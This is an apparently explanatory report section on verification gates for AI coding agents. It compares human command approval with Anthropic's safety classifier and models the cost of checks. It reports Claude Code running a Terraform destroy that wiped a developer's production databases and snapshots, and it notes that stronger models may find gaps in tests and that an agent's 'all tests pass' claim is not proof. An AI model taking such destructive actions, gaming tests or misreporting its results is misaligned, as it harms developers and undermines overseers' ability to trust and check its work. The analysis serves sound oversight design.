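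Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* describes a similar loss with Terraform, a tool that creates and removes servers and databases from a written description. The developer Alexey Grigorev gave Claude a file describing his whole setup, expecting it to finish removing some duplicates. Claude followed the file and ran a "destroy" command that removed two websites and 2.5 years of records. Amazon helped him restore the data within about a day. Grigorev has since added protection against deletion and now reviews every plan and runs destructive commands himself.

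### Where human approval helps

People seem to give more thought to approving a plan, as Grigorev now does, than to approving each command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users accept 97% of requests for permission to run a command but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. These rates don't measure how well people detect danger, because most commands are probably safe and users may reject a plan because they want something else.

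In a more direct test with 1,053 paid testers, researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command partway through a coding session. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's classifier, a model that reviews each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

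Adding human approval to the classifier would have raised the share of commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because the testers refused just six of the commands that the classifier allowed. Both would have allowed the other 110.

These are Anthropic's own figures for a feature it was promoting. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than a developer with a live database. Anthropic doesn't report how often the classifier blocks safe commands, which a team would need to know to estimate f. One customer, Gusto, saw a refusal in about 10% of sessions, but that figure includes both correct and mistaken refusals.

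Human approval is a poor gate when one person has to approve hundreds of commands. It works best when the decisions are few and consequential, such as whether to approve a migration plan and the final command that runs it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Will better models make enforcement unnecessary?

Talha Sheikh built Vector, a tool that uses Claude Code's hooks to run a project's checks when the agent tries to finish. In *Your coding agent doesn't always follow your rules* (2026), a talk at the AI Engineer Europe conference, he recalled showing it to an engineer from Anthropic, who told him that nobody would need it for long because another agent or model would be "so smart that you won't need enforcement". The remark is second-hand, from an engineer Sheikh didn't name, and isn't Anthropic's position. *Hidden Technical Debt of AI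 Systems* (2026) similarly predicts that almost all work on harnesses, including judges that decide when an agent may stop, will be absorbed into the next generation of models.

Sheikh replied that a more capable model isn't necessarily more reliable, and that giving an agent better instructions isn't the same as verifying its work.

The best evidence for the prediction comes from an engineer at Anthropic who built a harness for writing whole applications. One agent wrote the code, and a separate evaluator clicked through the running application and failed any stage that fell below a set standard. With Claude Opus 4.5, the evaluator found meaningful faults throughout. With Opus 4.6, the engineer could stop dividing the work into stages and run the evaluator once, at the end. The evaluator had become "unnecessary overhead" for tasks that the new model handled well alone, but it still helped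 with the parts at the edge of the model's ability.

This is one engineer's judgement of a few projects, without a count of faults. But it agrees with the model, in which a better agent has a lower e and a higher q and r. If e falls to 0.05 and q and r both rise to 0.98, the gate prevents an escaped fault in only about one change in 840, and it pays only if such a fault costs more than about $660. Many gates on routine work would no longer be worthwhile, but the gate before a $50,000 migration still would be.

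Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times per task on general assistant and customer-service work, with no tasks from coding benchmarks. Accuracy rose much faster than the study's overall reliability score. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another attempt, which supports Sheikh's distinction. However, recent models broke far fewer of the rules set for them, which is encouraging for a team hoping for a higher q.

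A better model can also make an old check less useful. It will fix more of the faults that the tests reveal, so the faults that remain will more often be ones the tests can't detect. It may also be better at finding gaps in the tests. Both effects lower d, which weakens the case for keeping the old gate and gives more reason to build a better check. In a discussion of *The Verification Horizon*, which concerns the rewards used to train coding agents, one contributor argues that each stronger model exposes new differences between what a test measures and what the user wants, so the checks must be rebuilt as models improve.

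Sheikh suggests a different use for enforcement, letting a cheaper model do the work, but gives no measurements. In the illustrative model, the original gate would let through 18.0% faulty changes from a cheaper agent with e = 0.45, slightly more than the better agent would produce with feedback alone. With the better check, the figure would be 4.5%. The saving therefore depends on a strong check and on the cheaper agent being able to repair what the check finds.

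The engineer also predicted that "another agent" could make enforcement unnecessary. If that agent decides whether the work goes ahead, it is itself a gate. One example is Anthropic's classifier, which became the default for most individual users and small teams in August 2026.

### Reliability and assurance

Better models can make an agent reliably run the check and act on the result. But a colleague who merges the change, a customer or an auditor may still need proof that the check ran, since they can't see how the agent usually behaves.

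A CI server's record proves that the full test suite ran, because it shows which tests ran, on which version of the code, and with what result. An agent's "all tests pass" message doesn't prove this, even if the agent runs the full suite every time.

The value of that record belongs in the cost condition. If it saves a reviewer A dollars of checking on each change, the gate pays when

ed(1 − qr)L + A > (1 − e)fB + C

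Even if the agent ran every check and repaired every fault it found, so that qr = 1, A could still make the gate worth having. A server that runs the tests and publishes the result without blocking anything would provide much of the same value, as long as someone looks at the result before accepting the work. A required check ensures that no change goes through without a recorded result.
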